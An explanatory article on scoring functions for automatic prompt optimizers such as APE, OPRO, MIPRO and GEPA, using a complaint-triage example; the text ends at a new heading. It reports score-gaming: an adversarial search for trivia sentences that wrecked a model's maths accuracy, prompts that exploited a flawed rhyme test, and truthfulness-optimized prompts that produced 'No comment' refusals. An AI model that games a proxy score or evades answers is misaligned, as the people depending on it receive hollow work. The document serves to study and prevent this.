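# Choosing scoring functions for automatically generated prompts, and human review before deployment

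## How prompts are generated and selected automatically

Automatic prompt optimization is the use of software to write and choose prompts for a language model. A prompt is the text that accompanies each input to the model. It usually contains an instruction describing the task and may also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples of inputs with their correct outputs. People have mostly written prompts by hand, repeatedly revising them after looking at a few answers. A prompt optimizer is a program that automates this work by proposing candidate prompts, usually written by a language model, running each one on a set of examples and keeping the one with the best results. The search changes the prompt but not the parameters of the target model, which is the model that will carry out the task with the chosen prompt.

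To compare candidates, the program needs a number for each. The people who want the prompt have to supply the scoring function, which is the rule that turns a candidate's outputs into that number. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the search in four steps. The program produces some initial candidates, evaluates them against a chosen measure, selects among them and creates new ones, and stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the scores level off, but none of these steps tests the measure itself.

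### Why wording changes the results

Searching over wordings is worthwhile because prompts with the same meaning can give different results. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested three instructions on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the target model. "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% correct answers, and "Let's solve the problem together" gave 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, gave 49.4%. In *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that the order and formatting of the material also matter, and they call the sensitivity unpredictable.

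The effect of a wording also depends on the model. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, searched for a replacement for "Let's think step by step" and found a sentence beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way". It raised the GSM8K accuracy of OpenAI's InstructGPT from 40.7% to 43.0%. When Yang and colleagues gave the same sentence to PaLM 2-L, accuracy was 58.8%, thirteen points lower than with "Let's think step by step". Prompts optimized on one model sometimes work on another, but this can't be assumed without a test. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, optimized prompts on the small open model Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, where the average over six tasks rose from 53.0 to 62.0.

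These models are old, but a few irrelevant sentences can also sharply lower a recent model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues used their optimizer to search for harmless-looking additions to the prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics. The most damaging addition it found was a few sentences of trivia about honey, the Nile and the sleep of dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10% because the model ended most of its responses with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. The search was deliberate, so the result is little evidence of how often such failures happen by accident.

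### An example: sorting complaints

Suppose an energy supplier receives 300 written complaints a day. Its head of customer service, who owns the task, wants a language model to take the text of each complaint and output a mark, urgent or not urgent, and a draft reply that an employee will check and send. She wants every complaint that involves danger, a loss of heating or power, or a customer in fragile health to reach a person within the hour. She also wants the replies to be correct and courteous, and to promise nothing the company will not do.

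The search starts from a seed prompt, and the company will measure any gain against it. The prompt is two sentences long. The first is an instruction to read the complaint and mark it urgent or not urgent, and the second is an instruction to draft a reply. Staff have recorded the correct mark, called the reference label, for each of 600 old complaints. One in five is labelled urgent. Two experienced complaint handlers and a compliance officer will review the winning prompt and its outputs, and the owner will decide whether to use it.

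For now, we use the simplest scoring function available, which is the share of complaints on which the model's mark matches the reference label.

### The search loop in Automatic Prompt Engineer

Zhou and colleagues gave the problem a compact form in 2022 with a method they called Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. With p standing for a prompt, the object of the search is

p* = arg max<sub>p</sub> E<sub>(Q,A)</sub> [ f(p, Q, A) ]

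Q is an input and A is its correct output. The function f gives the score on that example when the target model receives the prompt p followed by Q. In the complaints case, f is 1 if the mark matches the label and 0 if it does not. E is the expected value, which is the average of f over all the pairs of inputs and answers the task could present, weighted by how often each occurs. "Arg max" selects the prompt with the highest average, and this prompt is called p*. With the simple score, p* is the prompt that would lead the model to match the staff's labels on the largest share of all complaints.

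Nobody can compute p* exactly, because there are too many possible prompts to try and most of the complaints haven't arrived yet. APE therefore tests only a few dozen proposed prompts and estimates the expected value for each by averaging over the available examples.

1. Show a language model a few pairs of inputs and outputs (five in the main experiments) and ask it for the instruction that would lead from one to the other. Sample many answers. These are the candidates, 50 of them by default.
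2. Run every candidate on a small random subset of the training examples and compute its score.
3. Drop the candidates with low scores.
4. Run the survivors on a fresh subset, update their average scores, and drop the weak ones again, until only a few remain.
5. Score these few on the entire training set and return the highest.

The program filters candidates to save money. Suppose the energy supplier sets aside 200 of its labelled complaints for the search. Scoring 50 candidates on all of them takes 10,000 runs of the target model. With filtering, the program might score 50 candidates on 40 complaints (2,000 runs), the best ten on 40 others (400 runs) and the best three on all 200 (600 runs), or 3,000 runs in total. However, the first cut will throw out some good candidates, because a prompt that is right 85% of the time has a standard error of nearly six percentage points when scored on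 40 complaints.

Zhou and colleagues compared APE with an earlier method that uses the model's proposed instruction without any search, and APE did better on all 24 of their language tasks. Every instruction from the best model worked reasonably well on a simple task such as forming plurals, but half of the proposals for a harder task missed its point, which made selection more useful there. Averaged over the middle half of the results, APE's prompts scored 0.810 on new examples, compared with 0.749 for instructions written by human engineers. For the scoring function f, they chose agreement with the correct answer because they found that it tracked test results more closely than a score based on the model's probabilities.

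Another version of the method uses the language model to generate variants of the surviving prompts after each round. This step improved the pool of prompts but hardly changed the best one, and the default method omits it.

### Selection sets and held-out sets

The selection set is the set of examples on which a program scores and chooses candidate prompts. For the energy supplier, these are the 200 complaints above. The other 400 form a held-out set, used only for the final measurement, because the best of 50 prompts owes part of its score to luck with the particular complaints in the selection set. Suppose the seed prompt marks 164 of the 200 correctly (82%) and the winner marks 178 (89%). The company can find out how much of this apparent seven-point gain will last only by testing both prompts on the 400 held-out complaints.

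Published work does not always separate the data used to choose a prompt from the data used to test it. Yang and colleagues did not use a separate validation set, and their training accuracies were often 5 to 20% above their test accuracies. Their main results table lists the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pairing of models, so the test problems helped to choose the prompts reported there.

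### What later optimizers do with the score

By default, APE uses the score only to eliminate candidate prompts. Its successors also use the score, or the errors that lowered it, to write new prompts.

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, a program that improves a prompt by working from its mistakes. It runs the prompt on a batch of examples, collects the wrong answers, and asks a language model what flaw in the prompt could have caused them. It then asks for an edit that repairs the flaw. The "gradient" in the title is an analogy for the criticism, which is ordinary text and involves no calculus. Each round produces many edited prompts. A statistical procedure uses a limited number of test runs to pick the four most promising, and the next round starts from those.

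Yang and colleagues' method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), shows the language model up to 20 earlier prompts with their scores, sorted from worst to best, along with a few examples of the task. The model then writes eight new prompts meant to score higher. In one run, the search went from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training problems, to "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%, in six steps. When Yang and colleagues had the model write 50 instructions at once without this history, the best of the 50 was still the starting phrase. In APE's experiments, by contrast, further rounds added little, but those experiments used different models and tasks, and the extra rounds only asked for variants similar to good prompts, without showing the model any scores. The history of scores probably explains the difference.

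*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) introduces MIPRO, which chooses instructions and demonstrations together for systems that make several model calls in sequence. To obtain demonstrations, MIPRO runs the system on training inputs and keeps the runs whose final output scores above a threshold. It treats everything in those runs as correct, so a bad output with a high score can end up in the prompt as an example to imitate. MIPRO uses scores on small batches to fit a statistical model of which combinations of instructions and demonstrations tend to score well, then uses that model to choose the next combination to try. MIPROv2 is the version now in DSPy, a programming library for language-model systems.

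In GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), the scoring code returns a score and a written explanation, such as a compiler error or a list of unmet criteria. A language model uses this feedback and the record of the run to rewrite the prompt. The new version gets a full evaluation only if it beats its parent on the same small batch of examples. GEPA keeps prompts that have the best score on at least one example in the selection set, drops those that another prompt dominates, and picks the next one to rewrite at random, favouring prompts that lead on many examples. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for a version that always rewrote the current best prompt. GEPA uses separate sets of examples for feedback and selection.

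| Optimizer | Source | How the score guides the next candidates | How the score selects the winner | What the published result reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | Zhou and colleagues | Not at all by default | Successive subsets, then the full training set | Score on test examples |
| ProTeGi | Pryzant and colleagues | Wrong answers become written criticism | Small samples, with weak prompts dropped each round | Score on 150 test examples |
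| OPRO | Yang and colleagues | Earlier prompts appear with their scores | Highest training accuracy | Training accuracy by step, then test accuracy |
| MIPRO | Opsahl-Ong and colleagues | High-scoring runs become demonstrations; a statistical model picks combinations | Highest score on the full training or validation set | Task scores against other optimizers |
| GEPA | Agrawal and colleagues | Score and written feedback go into each rewrite | Highest average on the validation set | Score on a separate test set |

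APE is now mainly of historical interest. It remains the clearest statement of the loop, but Zhou and colleagues developed it on models that were replaced long ago. In 2025 and 2026, a team that wants to optimize a prompt is more likely to encounter MIPROv2 or GEPA. The testing tool DeepEval has its own version of MIPROv2, which keeps the original prompt as a candidate so that the search can fall back on it. A tutorial for the data-pipeline software Dagster, *Optimize the puzzle solver with MIPROv2*, includes it as a routine step. Such documentation shows what the tools offer, but not how many organizations use them.

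The tools require little input. In a DeepLearning.AI lesson, *optimizing agents with dspy optimizer*, the instructor asks for a scoring function and some data, and says that 20 records can be enough. If the user supplies no validation examples, the optimizer takes them from the training data. An older page of DSPy documentation describes a default that reuses 80% of the training set for validation. Either way, the user ends up with a selection set, but there is a held-out set only if someone put examples aside beforehand.

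The newer methods do not perform best on every task. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3 8B, the average score over six tasks was 45.2 for the unoptimized prompts, 47.8 after MIPROv2 and 54.9 after GEPA. But on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition problems, MIPROv2 lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 20.0%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites other studies in which simpler prompt search, or training the model's parameters, did better on some tasks.

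### The score and the quality of the work

All of these programs maximize the score, which may or may not be what the owner wants. Wahi uses two symbols that keep the difference in view. J is the true quality of a system's work, the average over the task's inputs of how well its outputs serve their intended purpose. Ĵ, read "J-hat", is the average of the score over the same inputs. For a prompt p, APE's objective can then be written in one line:

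Ĵ(p) = E<sub>(Q,A)</sub> [ f(p, Q, A) ]

The optimizer looks for the p with the highest Ĵ(p), and the owner wants the p with the highest J(p).

In the complaints case, the simple score compares marks with labels and ignores the replies. Two candidate prompts might both lead the model to mark 178 of the 200 complaints correctly, but with one it drafts careful replies and with the other it promises everyone compensation. The optimizer would rank them equally, though the owner would reject the second at once. Zhou and colleagues ran into this kind of problem when they searched for prompts that make answers truthful and found some that led the model to reply "No comment".

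A difference between J and Ĵ can be harmless. Wahi notes that if the score were too generous by the same amount for every output, it would still rank the outputs correctly, and the search would still select the better prompts. The difference does harm when the error is larger for some outputs than for others, because the search then favours prompts that produce the overrated ones. The clearest sign of this is a round in which Ĵ rises and J falls, but exploiting a fault in the score can also raise Ĵ without changing J.

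To notice either, someone has to learn about J by other means. J is an idealization that nobody observes directly, but expert review or independently written tests can approximate it. A held-out set cannot do this on its own. If the company applies the same scoring function to its 400 untouched complaints, it gets a less biased estimate of Ĵ, because the search did not use those complaints, but the function still does not assess the replies.

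### What follows from saving the prompt

The search produces a prompt that the company stores and places before every later complaint. Wahi contrasts this with a model that revises a single answer in response to feedback. A misleading explanation there may spoil one answer, whereas a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. Suppose the winning prompt makes the model mark complaints as not urgent whenever a relative or neighbour writes on the customer's behalf, and that 2% of complaints are of this type and ought to be urgent. The company then mishandles six complaints a day, or 180 in thirty days. Overall accuracy still looks fine, even though all these errors affect the people least able to write for themselves.

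Another advantage of prompts is that anyone can read them, whereas the model parameters that training changes are hard to interpret. The company can number its prompt versions and compare them to see which sentences the optimizer added. If complaints are handled badly after a change, it can restore the earlier prompt within minutes. Because models respond differently to the same words, the company should also record which version of the target model it tested each prompt for. Restoring an earlier prompt helps only with later complaints. It can't recall replies already sent or undo a three-day delay to an urgent case.

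Optimized prompts can also be long. In one of GEPA's experiments, the seed prompt was a single line asking for a search query, and the optimized prompt ran to about a page, with headings, strategies and an example about the population of Madeira. A reviewer can check that each sentence makes sense, but cannot work out their combined effect by reading alone. Any reader would have found the prompt with the honey and the dolphins odd, but few would have guessed that it lowers the score by 66 percentage points.

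## Choosing what the score measures

Before the search begins, the owner of the complaints task has to decide separately what makes a good mark and what makes a good reply. Each complaint has one correct mark, but a good reply can be worded in many ways, and no single reference text covers them all.

### Scores that need a reference answer

The simple score used so far checks whether each output exactly matches the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues call this execution accuracy. Some of their tasks use a looser comparison, which may, for example, ignore order when the answer is a set of words. The sample code in AWS's *Define evaluation methods*, which documents a prompt optimizer sold by Amazon's cloud business, ignores capitalization and stray spaces.

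Exact match suits tasks with one short answer that people agree on. It takes little compute, and anyone can check it. It typically fails by counting a difference in form as an error. A model that outputs "Urgent: smell of gas" has classified the complaint correctly but scores 0 against the label "urgent", so a prompt that only fixes the format can outscore one that improves the classifications. The score is also coarse. If every early candidate prompt gets a hard example wrong, they all score 0 on it, and the search can't favor the ones that came closest. AWS advises customers who write their own scoring code to prefer values between 0 and 1 over only 0 or 1, because the optimization then converges faster.

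The log probability of the correct answer is a finer measure. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so a program can read off how likely the model was to produce the reference answer A after prompt p and input Q:

f(p, Q, A) = log P(A | p, Q)

Suppose the correct mark is "urgent", and the model gives it a probability of 0.45 with one prompt and 0.05 with another. The model will probably output "not urgent" under both, so exact match scores both 0. Their log probabilities are −0.80 and −3.00, which shows that the first prompt is nearly right. *A Communication Theory Perspective on Prompting Engineering Methods for Large Language Models* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) lists log probability next to execution accuracy as a way of ranking candidates. It also describes a variant that needs no reference answers and picks the prompt whose text is most probable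 under a language model. That variant measures how ordinary the prompt's wording is, which may have little to do with how well the prompt works.

Log probability rewards confidence as well as correctness, so a prompt that leads to more errors can score higher. For example, suppose that under one prompt the model gives the correct mark a probability of 0.6 on all of 100 complaints. It gets every one right, and its average log probability is −0.51. Under another prompt, the probability is 0.95 on 90 complaints and 0.3 on the other ten. The model gets those ten wrong, but its average is higher, at −0.17. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every supplier gives.

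Zhou and colleagues compared the two scores on their 24 language tasks. For each task, they generated 250 instructions with InstructGPT and computed both scores and the test accuracy, using ten test examples per task. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, between each score and test accuracy. Execution accuracy correlated better across the tasks, and they made it their default. The result is a little less informative than it looks, because with ten examples accuracy can only change in steps of ten points. The comparison also favoured execution accuracy because test accuracy is the same type of measure. It shows which score better predicts the share of exact matches, which is enough for tasks where people want exact matches.

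The same researchers used probabilities to find their replacement for "Let's think step by step", because exact matching would have required a model to reproduce a whole page of reasoning word for word, which no model would do. They collected worked solutions that InstructGPT had written, threw out those with wrong answers, and searched for the opening phrase that made the remaining solutions most likely.

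For longer outputs, many people measure text overlap. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in the output and the reference text, and compares its length with the lengths of both. *TAPO* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead converts both texts into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. A threshold turns either measure into a pass or a fail.

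Overlap works tolerably well when a good output must contain roughly the same material as the reference, as with a short summary. It fails when a small change of wording reverses the meaning. Suppose the reference reply is "We will send an engineer today." The draft "We will not send an engineer today" shares six words with it in order and has a ROUGE-L score of 0.92. "Someone will visit this afternoon to repair your boiler" shares only one word with it and scores 0.13. With a threshold of 0.7, the false reply passes and the good one fails, so MIPRO could then use the false reply as a demonstration.

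Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives rough ranges from earlier studies for the correlation between automatic scores and human ratings: 0.40 to 0.60 for BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, and 0.70 to 0.85 for LLM judges. Commey warns that both correlations vary a great deal by task. Similarity is an especially odd choice for arithmetic, where Luo and colleagues used it, because a wrong answer in the right words still earns credit. Their 88% on one set of arithmetic problems is a similarity score, not the share of problems solved.

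### Rules, judges and preferences

Code can check many requirements without a reference text, such as whether a reply contains the case number, stays under 150 words or mentions a sum of money. Commey built his tests entirely from such rules, which check that an output is valid JSON (a strict data format), has the right number of bullet points, or contains a marker citing a source. He measures both the share of cases that pass every rule and the share of individual checks passed. The second measure distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure.

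Rules give the same result every time, and a failed rule shows what went wrong. But they check only what someone thought to write down, and often only indirectly. As Commey notes, a citation marker does not prove that the cited document supports the claim. A rule that forbids the word "compensation" will pass a reply that promises "a cheque for your trouble". Scoring code can also have bugs. AWS tells customers that their code must never crash and should return 0 on errors. The sample code also records the error message, but if nobody reads the log, a scoring bug looks like a bad prompt.

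An LLM judge can assess qualities that no simple rule captures, such as courtesy or whether a reply deals with the customer's problem. The owner writes a rubric that describes what each grade means, and a language model applies it to every output. The owner can then optimize for almost anything people can describe, but the score depends on how another model interprets the rubric. Judges also have biases, for instance towards longer answers, and their grades need to be calibrated against human grades.

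A default rubric can reflect priorities that the owner would reject. If a customer of AWS's optimizer specifies nothing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares each output with a reference answer and gives 0 to 3 points each for accuracy, completeness and expression. It then weights the three scores to suit the task, using 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 as the fallback. Under expression, AWS tells the judge that a more concise answer is always better unless there are special instructions, and adds, "THIS IS THE MOST IMPORTANT".

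That rubric could do harm in the complaints case. Suppose one candidate prompt produces a reply that tells a customer with a gas leak to open the windows, leave the house and ring the emergency line. The reply gets 3 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and, because it is long, 1 for expression, which gives a total of 2.30 with the fallback weights. A terse reply that leaves out the emergency line might get 3, 1 and 3, and score higher with a total of 2.40.

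AWS recommends that customers define their own evaluation, but the service merges a customer's rubric with the default one. It instructs the judge to give the customer's criterion a weight of 0.3 to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to 0.7 for the other dimensions, including the one that favours brevity.

Instead of grading outputs one at a time, a judge can compare two outputs for the same input and pick the better one. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, use such comparisons to choose a prompt without any reference labels. For two prompts i and j, let μ(i, j) be the probability that the judge prefers the output of i. If one prompt beats every other prompt more than half the time, it wins. There may be no such prompt, because preferences can run in a circle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The program then uses the Copeland score, the number of opponents that a prompt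 beats more than half the time:

C(i) = number of prompts j, other than i, with μ(i, j) > ½

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of candidates. Fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs, and comparing each pair on 40 complaints takes 49,000 judgements. Wu and colleagues avoid most of these comparisons. In each round, their program picks a prompt that could still plausibly be the best and compares it with another that the first has not yet clearly beaten. The resulting prompts were more accurate than those from the other label-free methods on 13 of 16 multiple-choice reasoning tasks. In a separate experiment on open-ended questions, choosing by pairwise comparison led to better prompts than choosing by independent grades from 1 to 5 in seven of eight combinations of judge model and task.

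Comparing answers does not help if the judge can't tell which one is right. On a task about geometric shapes, when two prompts led to different answers, Llama-3.3-70B picked the correct answer only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wu and colleagues raised this to 87% by switching to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They also warn that the search may favour stylistic patterns the judge prefers.

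Preferences have another weakness, which a better judge would not fix: every win counts the same, however much it matters. If a prompt produces slightly warmer replies to 95 complaints but omits a safety warning from the other five, it wins 95 comparisons to five. The winner is also only the best of its pool, so even if all 50 candidates are poor, one of them still has the highest Copeland score.

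The people who use the outputs can supply the preferences or grades. The energy supplier might ask customers to rate the replies, or record how often employees send a draft without changing it. This evidence comes closest to the actual work and can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but it is slow to collect and incomplete. Customers who reply to a survey differ from those who don't, and a customer whom the company has wrongly promised £200 will give a high rating. An employee in a hurry sends a mediocre draft unchanged. Commey roughly estimates that human evaluation of a thousand items costs over $1,000 and takes days, compared with $10 to $50 and hours for an LLM judge. Wu and colleagues consider human preferences impractical at the scale a prompt search needs. User feedback is more useful for choosing between a few finalists, or for revising the score after a trial, than for ranking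 50 candidates each round.

### Scoring the prompt as people will use it

A score is informative only about the conditions under which it was computed. Zhou and colleagues selected instructions by their accuracy without demonstrations, then added demonstrations to the same instructions. On 21 of the 24 tasks, the combination did at least as well as the demonstrations alone. On the other three, finding rhymes, naming the larger of two animals and giving the second letter of a word, adding demonstrations hurt performance.

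On the rhyming task, four of the five best instructions asked the model to capitalize the input word. This worked because the test counted every word as a rhyme for itself. One of these instructions scored 100% without demonstrations but 3% with demonstrations of real rhymes, which conflicted with the instruction. An instruction that asked for a rhyming word rose from 55% to 61% when demonstrations were added. When Zhou and colleagues selected instructions by their accuracy with demonstrations included, results on the other tasks were about as good or slightly better, and accuracy on rhymes fell less.

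Zhou and colleagues concluded that the scoring model should match the model that will carry out the task, because instructions selected with InstructGPT did much worse on GPT-3, and vice versa.

In the complaints case, the live system might add the customer's account history below the complaint, while the search scores prompts on the complaint alone. A prompt that performs well in the search might then lead the model to miss an urgent sentence when three pages of old bills follow the complaint. The optimizer should therefore score each candidate with the account history included, in the same order and format as in the live system, and on the version of the target model the company intends to use.

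### When one error costs more than another

Accuracy treats every error as equally bad. For the energy supplier, an urgent complaint that waits three days is much worse than an ordinary one that an employee reads too soon. Suppose a batch of 100 complaints from a quiet week contains 10 urgent ones instead of the usual 20. With prompt A, the model marks no complaints as urgent. With prompt B, it identifies nine of the ten urgent complaints but also marks 12 ordinary ones as urgent.

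| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent complaints caught | 0 | 9 |
| Urgent complaints missed | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| Cost, if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 1 | 200 | 32 |

An optimizer that maximizes accuracy picks prompt A, which is useless. If the owner judges a miss to be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, prompt B has a total penalty of 32 and prompt A has 200. Even a prompt that marks every complaint urgent would have a penalty of only 90.

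The scoring function gives 0 to a correct mark, −1 to a false alarm and −20 to a miss. The optimizer still maximizes the average score, so the search program does not have to change.

The owner doesn't need an exact figure to reject prompt A. If a miss is as bad as r false alarms, A has a penalty of 10r and B has a penalty of r + 12, so B is better whenever r exceeds about 1.3. The figure matters more when choosing between two serious candidates. A prompt C that catches all ten urgent complaints but raises 40 false alarms has a penalty of 40. B is better than C if r is 20, which gives B a penalty of 32, but C is better if r is 30, which raises B's penalty to 42. The company should try several values of r and see whether the best prompt changes. It should also check whether each false alarm does the same harm as their number grows. At 300 complaints a day, prompt C would send 150 to staff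 as urgent, and the real emergencies would wait in the same queue.

The mixture of examples in the selection set also affects accuracy. If B catches the same share of urgent complaints and raises false alarms at the same rate, its accuracy in a batch with the usual 20 urgent complaints is still about 87%, while A's falls to 80%. Selecting by accuracy would now give the right prompt, but only because the batch contained more urgent complaints. B is more accurate than A only when more than about 13% of the complaints are urgent.

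### Truthful answers with no information

Giving each error its own penalty works when all the errors concern the same decision. But the owner often wants several qualities, and a prompt can improve on one while getting worse on another. Zhou and colleagues studied such a case with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead people and models to repeat common falsehoods. They used 100 questions to choose among 200 candidate instructions and the other 717 to test the choice. Two models trained as graders decided whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The TruthfulQA paper reports that the graders agree with people over 90% of the time.

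The researchers selected the ten best instructions for truthfulness, the ten best for informativeness, and the ten with the highest share of answers that were both truthful and informative. The table gives each group's average test results.

| Ten instructions chosen for | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 91% | 29% | 20% |
| Informativeness | 65% | 76% | 41% |
| Both in the same answer | 68% | 74% | 41% |

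Choosing prompts for truthfulness alone produced instructions to avoid answering. One of the two highest-scoring prompts told the model not to answer questions about religion, politics or personal opinion. Given such instructions, the model often answers "No comment", which is never false but rarely useful. Prompts chosen this way produced answers that were both true and informative less often than a prompt written by people, which did so about 30% of the time.

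Choosing instructions for informativeness did as well on the joint measure as choosing for the joint measure itself, which is harder to explain. Most of these instructions probably led to true answers often enough that differences in their joint scores came mainly from informativeness. Nobody could have relied on this beforehand. On a task where the model is often wrong, choosing for informativeness alone could favour confident falsehoods.

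### Weighted sums, minimums and sets of trade-offs

The most common way to combine several measures is to add them with weights. Luo and colleagues write the score of a prompt P as

S(P) = w₁M₁(P) + w₂M₂(P) + … + wₙMₙ(P)

where each M is a measure and each w is its weight. In their system, a language model looks at the task and chooses both the measures and the weights. The options are similarity to the reference answer, variety of wording, complexity, and perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. When they replaced the combination with a single measure, results on five sets of arithmetic problems fell by between 1 and 13 points. These results are themselves similarity scores, so the experiment shows that several measures can guide a search towards higher similarity. It does not show that the outputs were better balanced.

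A weighted sum lets a gain in one quality offset a loss in another, at a rate that is hard to see. In the TruthfulQA results, any weight on truthfulness below about two-thirds favours the instructions chosen for both qualities, and any weight above it favours the ones that avoid answering. An owner who cares greatly about truth might well choose 0.7 and end up with instructions that produce replies like "No comment". The scales matter as much as the weights. If one measure ranges from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, equal weights leave the first with almost no influence. When a judge sets new weights for every grade, as in AWS's default, two replies to the same complaint may be graded with different weights.

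Some qualities should not be for sale. No amount of courtesy makes up for a missed gas leak. A hard minimum expresses this by rejecting every prompt that falls below a set level on one measure, and choosing among the rest by another. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, define the best feasible prompt as

x* = arg max<sub>x</sub> μ₁(x), subject to μⱼ(x) ≥ τⱼ for every other measure j

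Here μ₁ is the average on the main measure and τⱼ is the minimum for measure j. In each round, the program tests the remaining prompts on some examples and ranks them. Prompts that appear to meet the minimum come first, ordered by the main measure, followed by those that appear to fail, ordered by how close they come to meeting it. The program then drops the prompts at the bottom of the list.

Li and colleagues tested the method on summarization, using overlap with a reference summary as the main measure and setting a minimum score for brevity. One experiment had 100 candidate prompts and an average of ten test runs per prompt. The chosen prompt scored zero if it fell more than 10% short of the minimum. Dividing the runs equally among the prompts gave an average score of 0.044, while eliminating prompts in rounds gave 0.143. Equal division rarely found a good prompt that also met the minimum.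 The models were small and brevity is easy to measure, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. But it will still be easy to mistakenly select a prompt that does very well on the main measure and slightly violates the minimum.

A minimum hides the uncertainty in a prompt's measured performance. Suppose the owner requires the prompt to catch at least 95% of urgent complaints. The selection set has 200 complaints, 40 of them urgent, so a candidate can miss two and still pass. A prompt that really catches only 90% has about a 22% chance of missing two or fewer and passing. Among 50 candidates, several could pass this way. The minimum also applies to an average, so a prompt can meet it while missing every complaint from one small group of customers. Once a prompt passes, catching 99% instead of 95% doesn't improve its score.

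The owner can also postpone the choice and have the optimizer keep a set of prompts that make different trade-offs. *MO-CAPO* (2026) states that no single prompt is generally best on every measure. One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The optimizer discards the dominated prompts, and the rest form the Pareto set. GEPA uses a similar rule on individual examples to decide which prompts to rewrite. Here the measures are the owner's different aims, and she receives the set at the end.

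The clearest benefit is finding prompts that are better on one measure and no worse on the others, so choosing them requires no trade-off. *MOPrompt* (2025) reports a search for short, accurate prompts for classifying Portuguese texts as positive or negative. With one of the two models tested, the search found a prompt that matched the best competing prompt's accuracy of 97% and was 31% shorter.

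In other cases the set can be less helpful than it sounds. If the complaints prompts are measured by misses and false alarms, Prompt A, which marks nothing urgent, stays in the set because it has no false alarms, so neither B nor C dominates it. The prompt that marks everything urgent drops out, because C also has no misses and has fewer false alarms. With more measures, fewer prompts dominate others, and the owner may face a list of 30. Somebody still has to choose from it, and may do so without explaining why or comparing the consequences. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the set was easier to approximate than the single best prompt above a minimum. Elimination in rounds recovered about 90% of the range of trade-offs that exhaustive testing would have found, and equal division recovered a percentage in the low to mid 80s.

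### How a general improvement can harm one task

The owner needs to see the measures separately, whatever method combines them. The clearest evidence comes from Commey, who tested additions to prompts that most people would expect to be harmless or helpful. He wrote the prompts by hand rather than with an optimizer, and ran two small open models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three sets of 30 cases. In the first set, the model had to give information in strict JSON. In the second, it had to answer questions from supplied documents, with citations. The third tested whether it followed instructions about format, length and refusal.

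He compared five prompts. The baseline had a minimal system prompt (the text that sets the model's general behaviour). The others added a short reminder to follow instructions, a list of generic rules, a fully revised system prompt, or general guidance that told the model to respect the required format and sources. The table shows the number of cases in which Qwen 2.5 passed every check.

| Prompt | JSON extraction (of 30) | Answers from documents (of 30) | Following instructions (of 30) | Total (of 90) |
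|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| With short reminder | 4 | 24 | 20 | 48 |
| With generic rules | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| With revised system prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |
| With guidance that respects the format | 25 | 21 | 23 | 69 |

The generic rules raised extraction from 4 to 22 and lowered answers from documents from 26 to 9. These changes almost cancel out in the total, which fell from 50 to 48, so someone who saw only the total would conclude that the rules hardly mattered. The total is more misleading for the revised system prompt. It rose by 15, so an optimizer that maximized it would choose the revised prompt over the baseline, even though passes on answers from documents fell by ten.

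Llama 3 responded differently. With the generic rules, extraction rose only from 0 to 2, and answers from documents rose from 19 to 22. With the revised system prompt, extraction reached 28 and answers from documents fell to 16. So the same added text harmed one model on a task where it may have helped the other.

With 30 cases per task, only the large differences deserve much weight. Qwen fell from 26 to 9, and the 95% confidence intervals for those scores (70 to 95% and 17 to 48%) do not overlap. Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be chance. Commey generated many of the cases from templates, ran each one once, and wrote the tasks, prompts and checks himself. The gains on extraction also come largely from weak baselines, since the models often wrapped correct data in extra text that broke the format. Commey concludes only that people should test a prompt change against each task it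 might affect, and his results support this.

For the energy supplier, the owner combines several measures. The optimizer will reject any candidate prompt if its reply to any of the 200 selection complaints breaks a rule on money or safety wording. It will rank the rest by their penalty for wrong marks, with 20 points for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. Where two prompts have nearly the same penalty, an LLM judge will decide between them by grading their replies for correctness and courtesy. The report on each finalist will list misses, false alarms, broken rules and the judge's grades in separate columns. The owner writes all this down before the search starts, because once she has seen the candidates she could easily choose weights that favour the one she likes.

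## Checking the judge and the reference labels before the search

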